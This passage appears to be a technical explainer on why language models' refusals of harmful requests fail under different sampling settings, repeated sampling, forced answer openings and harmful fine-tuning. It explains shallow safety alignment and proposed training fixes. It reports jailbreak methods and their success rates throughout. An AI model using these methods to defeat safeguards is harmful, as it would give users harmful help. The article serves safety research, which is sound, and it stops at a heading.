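# Training language models for safety that holds across decoding strategies

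## How do sampling settings and forced openings change whether a model refuses?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Separate software then picks one token by a rule called the decoding strategy, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and many safety tests check this by asking each question once. But the same model can refuse under one decoding strategy and comply under another, or comply once someone else has written the first words of its answer. The training methods in this field try to make refusal depend less on how the software picks tokens by changing the probabilities themselves.

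### From scores to text

Each candidate token first gets a raw score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and temperature, written T, is a number that divides every score beforehand:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1. According to *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, the top token's probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0, and all tokens become equally likely as T grows without bound. Greedy decoding corresponds to the lower limit because it always picks the most probable token.

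Temperature alone leaves every token some chance of appearing, however improbable it is. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason practitioners almost always combine temperature with truncation. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and samples from them. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, typically 0.9 to 0.95, so the size of the set varies from step to step.

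When a model puts nearly all its probability on refusal words, top-p truncation may keep only those words, while top-k truncation still keeps k tokens, however unlikely most of them are. This fits the experiments in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025), where models gave harmful answers considerably more readily under top-k than under top-p.

A forced prefix, unlike a sampling setting, changes the text that the model continues. The user or the software writes the opening words of the answer, and the model continues from there. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this prefill in its documentation and describes it as a way to constrain part of a response. Prefill can also start a model partway through a harmful answer that it would almost never begin by itself. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave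 safety-trained models increasingly long openings of a harmful answer, and the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

Not every user can change the sampling settings or force an opening. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware controls every setting, but on hosted models the provider decides. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k, or that include a prefill. Anthropic had already blocked non-default sampling values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. These limits reduce what an outsider can change, but they don't alter the model's probabilities, and a user can still ask the same question many times.

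### A worked example

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts to comply, and that the refusal token scores 5 points higher. At temperature T, the softmax formula then gives the compliance token a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(5/T)). With the same scores, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases that probability about elevenfold, from 0.7% to 7.6%.

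Adding top-p sampling with p = 0.9 after the temperature makes the model always refuse at temperatures 1 and 2. The refusal token holds 99.3% and 92.4% of the probability at those temperatures, both above 90%, so the software discards the complying token. At temperature 3 the refusal token holds only 84.1%, so the complying token stays in the set with its full 15.9%. The protection therefore ends abruptly once the refusal token's probability falls below 90%. Top-k sampling with k = 2 would remove neither token at any temperature.

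Repetition matters as much as temperature. If each answer complies with probability p, independently of the others, then N answers are all refusals with probability (1−p)^N, and the chance of at least one compliance is

1 − (1−p)^N

Suppose a model has a 0.67% chance (p) of complying each time it receives a harmful request. A single test would show a refusal about 993 times in 1,000, but if attempts are independent, someone who asked 100 times (N) would have about a 49% chance of getting the model to comply at least once.

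| Temperature | Compliance per answer | Per answer with top-p 0.9 | At least one in 100 answers, no truncation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0% | 49% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 0% | 99.96% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 15.9% | over 99.99% |

Real models are messier. Many different tokens can open a compliant answer, and an answer that opens agreeably may still end in a refusal.

### Counting failures

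The usual summary measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful completion under a stated test condition. A completion is harmful if it gives the requested help. Qi and colleagues use the term only for tests that involve an attack and otherwise call the measure a harmfulness rate, but they compute both the same way.

The number of answers per request is part of the test condition, and so is the judge that labels them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the rate for n requests and up to K answers each as

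ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1(at least one of the K answers to request i passes the judge)

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The formula counts requests, not answers, so a larger K can only push the figure up. They sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each at temperature 0.8. In the baseline run on those requests the rate had been 0% under every judge. With 100 answers it became 100% according to a judge that looks only for stock refusal phrases, and 50% according to a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, which the phrase-matching judge counts as successes. The 50% is therefore the more believable figure, although the accuracy of that judge is itself unestablished.

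### How often does the decision flip?

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) looked at single requests rather than totals. It tested four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) on 876 harmful requests without any attack wording, 491 from the AdvBench test set and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered each request in 20 sampling configurations, which combined four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the sampler's random draws. Larsen switched off top-k and top-p. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled all 70,080 answers as refusal, partial help or compliance. A request counted as flipped if its 20 labels weren't all the same.

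The share of requests that flipped ranged from 18% for Gemma 3 to 28% for Qwen 3, with an average of 24.9%. Many of these flips were mild, from a refusal to hedged, partial help. When Larsen merged the labels into two, the average fell to 17.8% if partial help counted as compliance and to 11.4% if it counted as refusal. Requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable, with 89% below Larsen's stability threshold, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A fair part of the overall average therefore comes from requests for copyrighted passages, where the line between harmful and harmless is blurry.

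To isolate the effect of temperature, Larsen compared only the five seeds within each setting. The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Llama 3.1's rate rose most, from 5.1% to 23.6%. Gemma 3's rose from 4.9% to 12.6%, and Qwen 3's levelled off after temperature 0.7.

Some requests flip even at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy. Part of the cause is probably rounding in the graphics processors, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Qwen 2.5 produced five identical greedy answers for only 17.6% of requests. The judge also contributed, since at least 9 of the 81 greedy flips for Qwen 2.5 came from different labels on identical texts. The increase of about 12 points therefore reflects the effect of temperature better than the 19.4% does. Larsen had no human labels to check the judge against and tested no large models.

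Outright compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of answers, even though flips were most common there. Other studies disagree about whether temperature weakens refusals at all. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a refusal benchmark, six models behaved almost the same under greedy decoding as under ordinary sampling. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), attack success rose for most models between temperatures 0 and 1.0, but by very different amounts. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), temperature had a stronger effect than top-p or top-k, with a sharp rise above 0.8 on one set of disguised harmful requests.

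*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the best explanation for much of this. They drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 decoding configurations, using two Llama 2 chat models. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% in almost every configuration and changed only at the highest temperatures. However, the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, k and p, because the distribution of risk across requests had changed. Many risky requests became somewhat less risky, and many that had been practically safe gained a small chance of succeeding.

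Suppose 20 out of 100 requests always succeed against one model and the other 80 never do, while against a second model every request succeeds a fifth of the time. With one answer per request, both models have a 20% success rate. With 49 answers per request, where one success is enough, the first model stays at 20% but the second rises to practically 100%. A benchmark that reports the average of single answers would give both models the same score.

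A model that rarely gives harmful answers will still give some if it is sampled enough times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0 to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. The figures were 1.0% and 27.1% for Phi-4, and 0.3% and 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the most robust of the five models. Few people will ask a question 10,000 times, but providers constantly answer queries on that scale. Angell and colleagues calculate that a service with a million daily queries would still give about one harmful answer a day if the risk per query were one in a million.

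Newer models have the problem too. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) took requests that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each at temperature 2.0. The models included Qwen3.8-27B and three Gemma 4 models. On average, 91.9% of the answers were still coherent refusals, but depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests had at least one coherent non-refusal among the ten. If every answer independently had the same 8.1% chance of not being a coherent refusal, 57% of requests would have at least one such answer. Incoherent answers explain some of the difference, since they are included in the 8.1% but aren't coherent non-refusals. The rest is presumably because non-refusals are concentrated in a minority of requests. Not every non-refusal is harmful, and some of the test requests were harmless ones that the models had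 refused by mistake.

### Three ways to train a refusal

Developers train models to refuse during post-training, the stages that follow initial training on large amounts of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides these stages into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Safety training relies mostly on the first two.

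Supervised refusal training uses pairs of a harmful request x and a written refusal y. It adjusts the model π to minimise

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which means raising the probability of each word of the refusal, given the request and the refusal so far. In the worked example this widens the 5-point gap. Every position that the loss touches lies somewhere along a refusal, so ordinary data of this kind contain no half-finished harmful answer for the model to abandon.

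The second method needs a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ q) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / q(y))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. The result is zero if π and q are identical and positive otherwise. If π refuses with probability 99.3% and q is split evenly between refusing and complying, the result is about 0.65 (with natural logarithms). Each term is weighted by π(y), which matters for safety because differences on outputs that π rarely produces barely affect the result. If two models behave alike except in how they continue after the complying token of the example, that difference has a weight of 0.007.

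In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank pairs of answers and developers train a second network, the reward model r, to predict the rankings. The language model then writes answers and learns to earn high rewards without straying far from its starting point q, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it. The objective is to maximise

E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ q)

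with the answers y drawn from π itself, which makes this on-policy training. The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. A large β limits the damage when the model finds answers that the reward model overrates, though it also limits how far refusals can move from q. The reward model grades only what the model happens to write, and a harmful opening with a probability of 0.7% turns up seven times in 1,000 samples.

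Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the reward model. It starts from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to q(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the request alone. The next step, which *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model of human choice: the probability that a person prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the subtraction the awkward term cancels, which leaves a loss to minimise directly:

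−log σ( β · log(π(y⁺|x) / q(y⁺|x)) − β · log(π(y⁻|x) / q(y⁻|x)) )

For safety, y⁺ is typically a refusal and y⁻ a harmful answer to the same request. Standard DPO is an offline method because it takes both from a fixed dataset, which may contain answers unlike any the model would now write.

None of the three objectives includes a decoding strategy or a forced prefix. Qi and colleagues found that training with these objectives changes a model's output mainly in the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

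### What the training has to achieve

The goal is to keep the probability of a harmful completion below some small number ε for every combination of harmful request, decoding strategy, and opening drawn from chosen sets. The set of openings includes the empty one.

The bound ε cannot be zero, because without truncation every possible text keeps some probability. How small it must be depends on the number of tries. Under a worst-of-N standard with N = 100, keeping the chance of any harmful completion below 1% requires an ε of about 0.01%. In the two-token example, where the original score gap was 5, this takes a gap of 9.2 at temperature 1 and 18.4 at temperature 2. The requirement must state which decoding strategies it covers, because a high enough temperature makes the effect of any finite gap negligible. A separate requirement has to cover over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests,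 because a model that refuses everything also meets the bound.

Forced openings are harder to handle than sampling settings. Once an opening is forced, what matters is the probability of a harmful completion given that opening. This can be close to 1 even if the model would write the opening by itself only once in a million answers. Training therefore has to make harmful completions unlikely after these openings too, although the model's own samples almost never contain them.

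## Why does standard safety training act mainly on the first few tokens?

Standard safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, which explains why a forced opening can undo a refusal. Qi and colleagues described this pattern, called shallow safety alignment, in a June 2024 paper later published at ICLR 2025. They compared two base models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, with the chat versions each company built from them. A base model has learned from large amounts of text but has had no training in refusal.

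### What the comparison found

The chat models begin their refusals with almost the same words each time. On the 330 harmful requests of the HEx-PHI test set, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then started the base models' answers with openings like these, let the models finish, and had GPT-4 judge the results.

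| Forced opening | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had not been trained to refuse, but when a response began with the first words of a refusal, they usually continued refusing. Base models learn from human writing, and people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore bring measured harm close to zero by making a few refusal openings very likely, without changing how the model predicts later tokens.

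In the extreme case, training would lower the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leave the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The model would then pass any test in which it writes the whole answer itself, but it would complete the harmful answer whenever someone supplied the first token.

Qi and colleagues tested how close real chat models come to this. They took harmful answers to the same 330 requests, written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fed them one token at a time to each chat model and its base model. At each position they computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

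The researchers point out that KL divergence doesn't show which model is safer, so the forced-prefix test is stronger evidence. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, 51.5% when given 10, and 57.0% when given 40. Most of the rise from near zero therefore came within the first five tokens.

Fine-tuning on harmful data also undoes safety training mainly at the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and tracked the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each parameter's change. The gradient and the shift in token probabilities were both largest at the first few tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two update steps and to 87.9% after six.

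### Newer models

Newer models still have this weakness. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) forced four chat models to begin their answers to 384 AdvBench requests affirmatively, and had people rate the answers. The attack success rate was 23.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 85.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 90.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96.1% for Qwen-3-8B, so the oldest model was the most robust. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 49.6% across five models for forced openings of 5 to 25 tokens, without the defence it tests.

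Bach and colleagues measured where in an answer training changed the probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B, which high failure rates after a forced opening don't show by themselves. The KL divergence between the chat and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on. This decline matches the 2024 result, although 0.5 is still well above zero.

A few early tokens can also make a reply safer. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write an explicit decision to comply or refuse before each reply. When they forced the decision to be a refusal, every reply was safe, even before any extra training. Some of this effect may be plain instruction-following, since the prompt specified a format in which the reply comes after the decision. The result still fits the idea that a few early tokens determine the rest of the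 reply.

### Young's harm horizon

None of these measurements explains why training stops at the opening. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation, with no experiments, for on-policy training with a KL penalty. The objective is the one used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, written with harm in place of reward. Training minimises

λ · E(Harm(y)) + KL(π ‖ q)

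where Harm(y) is a score between 0 and 1 for a complete answer y, q is the base model, and λ sets how much harm counts against the penalty.

Young follows the harm that one should expect as the answer grows. After t tokens it is

hₜ = E( Harm(y) | y₁ … yₜ )

which averages over all the ways in which the model might finish. Each new token moves this expectation up, down or not at all, and the moves add up to the difference between the expected harm at the outset and the actual harm at the end. The gradient of expected harm splits up in the same way:

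∇E(Harm) = Σₜ E( Cov( hₜ , ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) )

∇ log π describes how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the log-probability of the token yₜ. Cov is the covariance over the model's possible choices of that token, and the outer average is over openings generated by the model. If every possible token at position t leads to the same expected harm, hₜ is constant there, so its covariance with ∇ log π is zero.

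The proof uses the fact that only the change in expected harm at position t covaries with the model's choice of token t. Earlier changes are already fixed when the model makes that choice, so they can't covary with it. Later changes average out to zero because the expectation already accounts for them.

Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of initial tokens that fully determines an answer's harm. Tokens past the horizon can't change the expected harm, so its gradient at those positions is exactly zero. If "I cannot" already guaranteed a harmless answer and "Sure" a harmful one, training to reduce expected harm would provide no signal at the tokens that follow.

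### A short worked sequence

Suppose a model writes a three-token answer. The first token starts a refusal 60% of the time and complies 40% of the time. If the first token complies, the second continues the harmful answer 90% of the time and switches to a refusal 10% of the time. The third token affects only the wording.

Before the model writes anything, expected harm is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A refusing first token lowers it to 0, and a complying one raises it to 0.9. After a complying first token, the second token changes it to either 1 or 0. The third token does not change it.

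When the parameter is the gap between two tokens' scores, the covariance is p(1−p) times the difference in their expected harm, where p is the probability of the more harmful token. For the opening choice, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.216. For the choice to continue or turn back, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09, but the model reaches that choice in only 40% of its samples, which reduces the figure to 0.036. If the model never turned back, the harm horizon would be one token and the second figure would be zero.

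Suppose training lowers the probability of the complying token to 0.67%, as in the previous section's two-token example, while the odds for the token after it stay at 90 to 10.

| Gradient at | With 40% compliance | With 0.67% compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1, refuse or comply | 0.216 | 0.006 |
| Token 2, continue or turn back | 0.036 | 0.0006 |
| Token 3, wording | 0 | 0 |

The training signal at the second token has shrunk sixtyfold because the model now rarely begins with the complying token. Someone who forces that token still gets a harmful answer 90% of the time. As training teaches the model to refuse at the first token, it removes the samples from which the model could have learned to refuse after starting to comply.

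*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) had already shown something similar for whole answers. If the rewards for a prompt barely vary, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, even if the average reward is poor. Young's version distributes this over positions. The average squared move in expected harm at position t, which Young calls harm information and writes Iₜ, adds up over all positions to the total variance of harm. The gradient Gₜ at position t then obeys

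‖Gₜ‖² ≤ Iₜ · F

where F limits how strongly the parameters can affect a token's probability. In the example, the total variance falls from 0.23 to 0.006, so little signal remains anywhere.

### Does an early prefix really settle the harm?

An exact harm horizon almost never exists, because it would require that no continuation could change the verdict, and without truncation every continuation has some probability. For real models only the bound matters, and it implies that the training signal after the opening is weak, whereas the theorem implies it is zero.

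Qi and colleagues found that starting a response with a few words of refusal greatly reduced harm, even in a base model. Expected harm for the Llama-2-7B base model was 68.6% with no refusal opening, 16.4% after "I cannot" and 5.4% after "I cannot fulfill". The first two words accounted for most of the drop, but the third still removed two thirds of the remaining harm. In the chat version, harm was 0% after every refusal opening they tried.

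The evidence from harmful openings is less clear. The rate was 56.1% after 20 forced tokens and 57.0% after 40, which is consistent with an early horizon, but it levelled off far below 100%. An average can't show whether the outcome was already fixed for each request but differed between requests, or whether many answers could still have gone either way.

The assumption is weaker still for text that the model would not write by itself. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats refusal as an absorbing state in a Markov chain, meaning a state that the model never leaves once it enters. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by placing a short harmful span at a random point inside a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it continued without returning to a refusal in more than 75% of cases.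 The criterion was lenient, since it counted any 50-token continuation without a stock refusal phrase. Even so, a refusal is clearly not absorbing when outsiders can edit the text. Young's theorem still holds because its averages are taken over the model's own samples, in which such edits practically never occur.

Young also concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to the standard objective, but this depends on how often the base model turns back after a complying token. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal solution multiplies the base model's probability for each complete answer by exp(−λ · Harm) and rescales. In the worked sequence, with λ = 5 and the original probabilities as the base model, this reduces harm after a forced complying token from 90% to about 6%, so the alignment is not shallow. If the base model turned back only once in 1,000 times, harm would stay near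 87%.

The optimum is shallow when the base model almost never turns back from a harmful response on its own, or when λ is small, the case Young's equilibrium result covers. Otherwise, the objective favours a deeper solution than training finds, probably because the model samples the harmful branch too rarely to learn from it.

### When the model can already finish the refusal

Young presents the theorem as also covering DPO, but the proof requires answers sampled from the current model, and supervised refusal training and standard DPO use fixed texts. In June 2026, Lyu and colleagues published a different explanation for these methods. They call it autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a next-token predictor to continue in the direction the text has already taken.

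When a model is trained on a written refusal, the supervised loss pushes each token's score up with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 1% gets a push of 0.99, whereas a token at 99% gets one of 0.01. Base models give the first words of a refusal a low probability, because many of them are more likely to comply. Once those words are in place, the models can already complete the refusal, so most of the learning happens on the opening tokens.

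Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem by assuming near-certainty. For any small ε there must be a position after which the base model gives each next token of the training answer a probability above 1 − ε. Each later token then contributes at most

C · √(2ε) / (1 − ε)

to the gradient of the supervised loss, where C limits how strongly the parameters can move the scores. With ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying C is about 0.14. DPO gets a similar bound because its gradient is a weighted difference between the same kind of terms for the refusal and for the harmful answer. The theorem extends the result over many update steps, on the condition that the total change in the parameters stays small.

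They then measured the probabilities on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5 for both kinds of answer, far from near-certainty. At ε = 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1. The sensitivity of the softmax probabilities to the scores can never exceed 1 anyway, so the bound adds no constraint at the measured values.

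Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements support only a weaker version of their assumption. They argue that 0.5 is a high probability for one exact token, since many wordings can express the same refusal. This is a fair point about behaviour, and it explains why a model that starts refusing continues to refuse. It doesn't support the claim about gradients, because the supervised loss scores exact tokens and a token at 0.5 still gets half the maximum gradient. Most of that gradient probably teaches the model which wording to use, since the alternatives at that point are mainly other ways of refusing. Late tokens may therefore receive a substantial gradient that has little to do with safety, which is closer to Young's covariance argument than to the claim that the total gradient is small.

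Late tokens in a refusal also differ from late tokens in a harmful answer. Ordinary refusal data cover only refusals, whereas Qi and colleagues measured KL divergence along harmful answers, and forced prefixes also place the model partway through a harmful answer. For supervised training, Qi and colleagues gave a simpler explanation that needs no bound on gradients: people don't naturally write answers that begin harmfully and then refuse.

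Lyu and colleagues' argument also applies to DPO. The rejected answer in a DPO pair is usually a harmful text, so training lowers the probability of its later tokens. If the model were nearly certain of those tokens, training would barely lower their probability. At a probability of 0.5 the effect is moderate, but making one exact harmful token less likely can make a paraphrase of it more likely. DPO trains on text that follows a harmful opening, but it doesn't train the model to refuse from that point.

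### Does the signal fade with distance?

In November 2025, before either of these theories appeared, Bach and colleagues attributed this to token position itself. They define the gradient magnitude at position t as the length of the vector ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) and argue that it shrinks along an answer for two reasons. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes the signal as it passes through the attention layers. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so they receive gradient from more loss terms than later tokens do.

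The paper supports this explanation with an argument about architecture but no measured gradients, and it is the least convincing of the explanations. In a transformer, every position passes through the same number of layers, and supervised training processes all positions of an answer at once. Later loss terms send gradient back through the internal states of earlier positions, but all positions share the same weights, so there is no separate set of late-position weights for training to neglect. The gradient measurements by Qi and colleagues don't show whether the explanation is right either. Their early peak appeared when they trained a refusing model on harmful answers. The model gave very low probability to the openings of those answers, so the 1 − p rule predicts the same peak without any fading.

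Results from mathematics also count against an inherent fade. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, March 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with fine-tuned versions of it on competition problems, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning left between 83% and 98% of token positions almost unchanged, depending on the method. The average change was highest near the start and rose a little again towards the end, but individual answers had large changes scattered throughout. Supervised fine-tuning shifted probabilities along the whole answer, with an extra peak at the start. Training can evidently change late positions when it provides a signal there. In mathematics, a step halfway through can still decide whether the answer is right, so we would expect late changes under Young's account too.

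Bach and colleagues also contribute a measure they call "base-favored tokens", meaning tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. They take these as signs of unfinished safety training. They counted about 45 such tokens at the first positions after harmful requests with forced openings, and 35 from the fifteenth position on. For harmless requests, the counts were 30 and 25. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

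The counts are hard to interpret as evidence of undertraining. Probabilities sum to 1 in both models, so wherever the two distributions differ, some tokens must be more probable in the base model. If training had left the chat model unchanged, there would be no base-favored tokens. The falling count therefore mainly shows that the models become more alike, which the KL curve already shows. The comparison also paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of generation rather than from safety training.

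Their most informative experiment changes the decoding and leaves the weights alone. They ran the base and chat models side by side and, at each step, lowered the score of every token that was more likely under the base model, in proportion to the gap between the two models. When the first four tokens of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's response were forced, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most general benchmark scores moved by a point or two, but the score on one test of recognising toxic text fell from 53.3 to 48.6.

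This method can only amplify differences that already exist between the chat model and its base model after the forced opening. The result therefore suggests that safety training affects predictions past the fourth token, but too weakly to change the output by itself. This interpretation is tentative because the intervention was drastic (it raised the KL divergence at late positions from about 0.5 to about 6) and an incoherent answer would also count as a failed attack.

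### Where the three accounts part

| Account | Training analysed | Why later tokens learn little about safety | When they would learn more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young | Reward on the model's own samples, with a KL penalty | The choice of token no longer changes expected harm | When harm is still open in the sampled answers, or a separate penalty applies |
| Lyu and colleagues | Supervised training and DPO | The base model already predicts them | When the correct next token is improbable |
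| Bach and colleagues | All token-by-token training | The gradient weakens with distance from the start | When training adds pressure at late positions |

All three imply that more of the same training would do little for answers that have already begun harmfully, but that, for different reasons, changing the training signal could help. Lyu and colleagues' reasoning predicts a strong gradient from a refusal placed after a harmful opening, as in a recovery example, because the model assigns such a refusal a very low probability. Young arrives at a recovery penalty, an extra term that rewards turning back after harmful prefixes from an outside source. Bach and colleagues move their penalty on base-favored tokens from decoding into training.

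The accounts disagree about what effect safety training has after the opening. In a simplified model with separate parameters for each position, Young finds that late positions with no information about harm stay close to the base model. An appendix allows for weights shared across positions, as in real transformers. Changes meant for the opening then also affect later positions, so the KL divergence there can be well above zero. Past an exact harm horizon, however, these effects are unrelated to harm. Young predicts that after a harmful opening, the chat model is about as likely as its base model to return to a safe response.

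The late KL divergence of 0.5 in Llama 3.1 8B fits the shared-weights explanation. The amplification experiment fits it less well, because amplifying spillover unrelated to harm should not produce safe answers. The direct test is to give a chat model and its base model the same harmful openings, cut to different lengths, and compare how often each avoids a harmful continuation at each length. Llama-2-7B-Chat did so in 43% of cases after 40 forced tokens, but we can't tell how much of that came from safety training without the base model's rate on the same openings.

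## Does fine-tuning on outputs sampled under many decoding settings help?

In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed collecting the answers a model gives under many decoding settings and training on them. They had shown that changes to temperature, top-k or top-p could draw harmful answers from safety-trained models. The survey *Recent advancements in LLM Red-Teaming* (2024) cites their work as a reason for more comprehensive alignment.

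In generation-aware alignment, a developer takes a set of harmful requests and samples the model's answers to each across a grid of temperatures, top-k values and top-p values. The grid should expose failures that don't appear at a single default setting. A classifier sorts the answers into safe and harmful, and the developer fine-tunes the model towards the safe ones. Since the model wrote the safe answers itself, nobody has to write refusals by hand.

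Most of the later evidence on this idea is indirect. Researchers who re-ran the grid of decoding settings used it to attack models, not to train them, and recent studies of self-generated safety data don't use the grid. Together, these studies provide fairly good evidence for training on a model's own refusals, but weak evidence for varying the decoding settings.

### What the grid contains

The grid varies one parameter at a time across 49 settings: 20 temperatures from 0.05 to 1.0, 20 values of p over the same range, and nine values of k from 1 to 500. Testing every combination would take 3,600 settings. When Qi and colleagues sampled one answer per setting and kept the worst, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests and 84.3% of the 100 requests in MaliciousInstruct. They left out the system prompt (the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation), which may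 have raised both figures.

Huang and colleagues' attack sampled eight answers per setting, or 392 per request. At that rate, a training set of 5,000 harmful requests needs almost two million answers, and the classifier has to label every one. A developer could instead start with a short temperature sweep, which *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* recommends as a diagnostic because some models get much worse under sampling while others barely change.

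Some of those two million answers would be near-duplicates. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that top-p sampling with p = 1.0 at temperature 1 is the same as plain sampling at temperature 1, and that top-k with k = 1 should match greedy decoding. The overlap goes further for a model that usually refuses. Take the two-token model from earlier, which complies 0.67% of the time at temperature 1:

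| Source of 49 answers | Expected number of compliant answers |
| --- | --- |
| 20 temperature settings | 0.023 |
| 9 top-k settings | 0.054 |
| 20 top-p settings | 0.007 |
| Whole grid | 0.084 |
| 49 draws at temperature 1 | 0.33 |

The grid finds about a quarter as many failures as the same number of plain samples at temperature 1. Temperatures below 1 make the rare token rarer, and every top-p setting except p = 1.0 removes it. Top-k does best, which fits the result for Llama 3.1 8B in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*. Real models have many more tokens, so the ratio will differ, but a grid that stops at temperature 1 is a poor way to find answers the model rarely gives.

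Chouldechova and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They attribute the grid's success as an attack to drawing many answers at high-randomness settings rather than to varying the settings. They also tried temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, which the original grid lacks. At 2.0, sampling 50 answers per request from Llama 2 7B Chat produced at least one success on 83% of 160 requests from an earlier benchmark. Some of those requests were harmless, such as one about how adult websites charge their subscribers, so 83% overstates the danger.

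### How many samples does a rare answer take?

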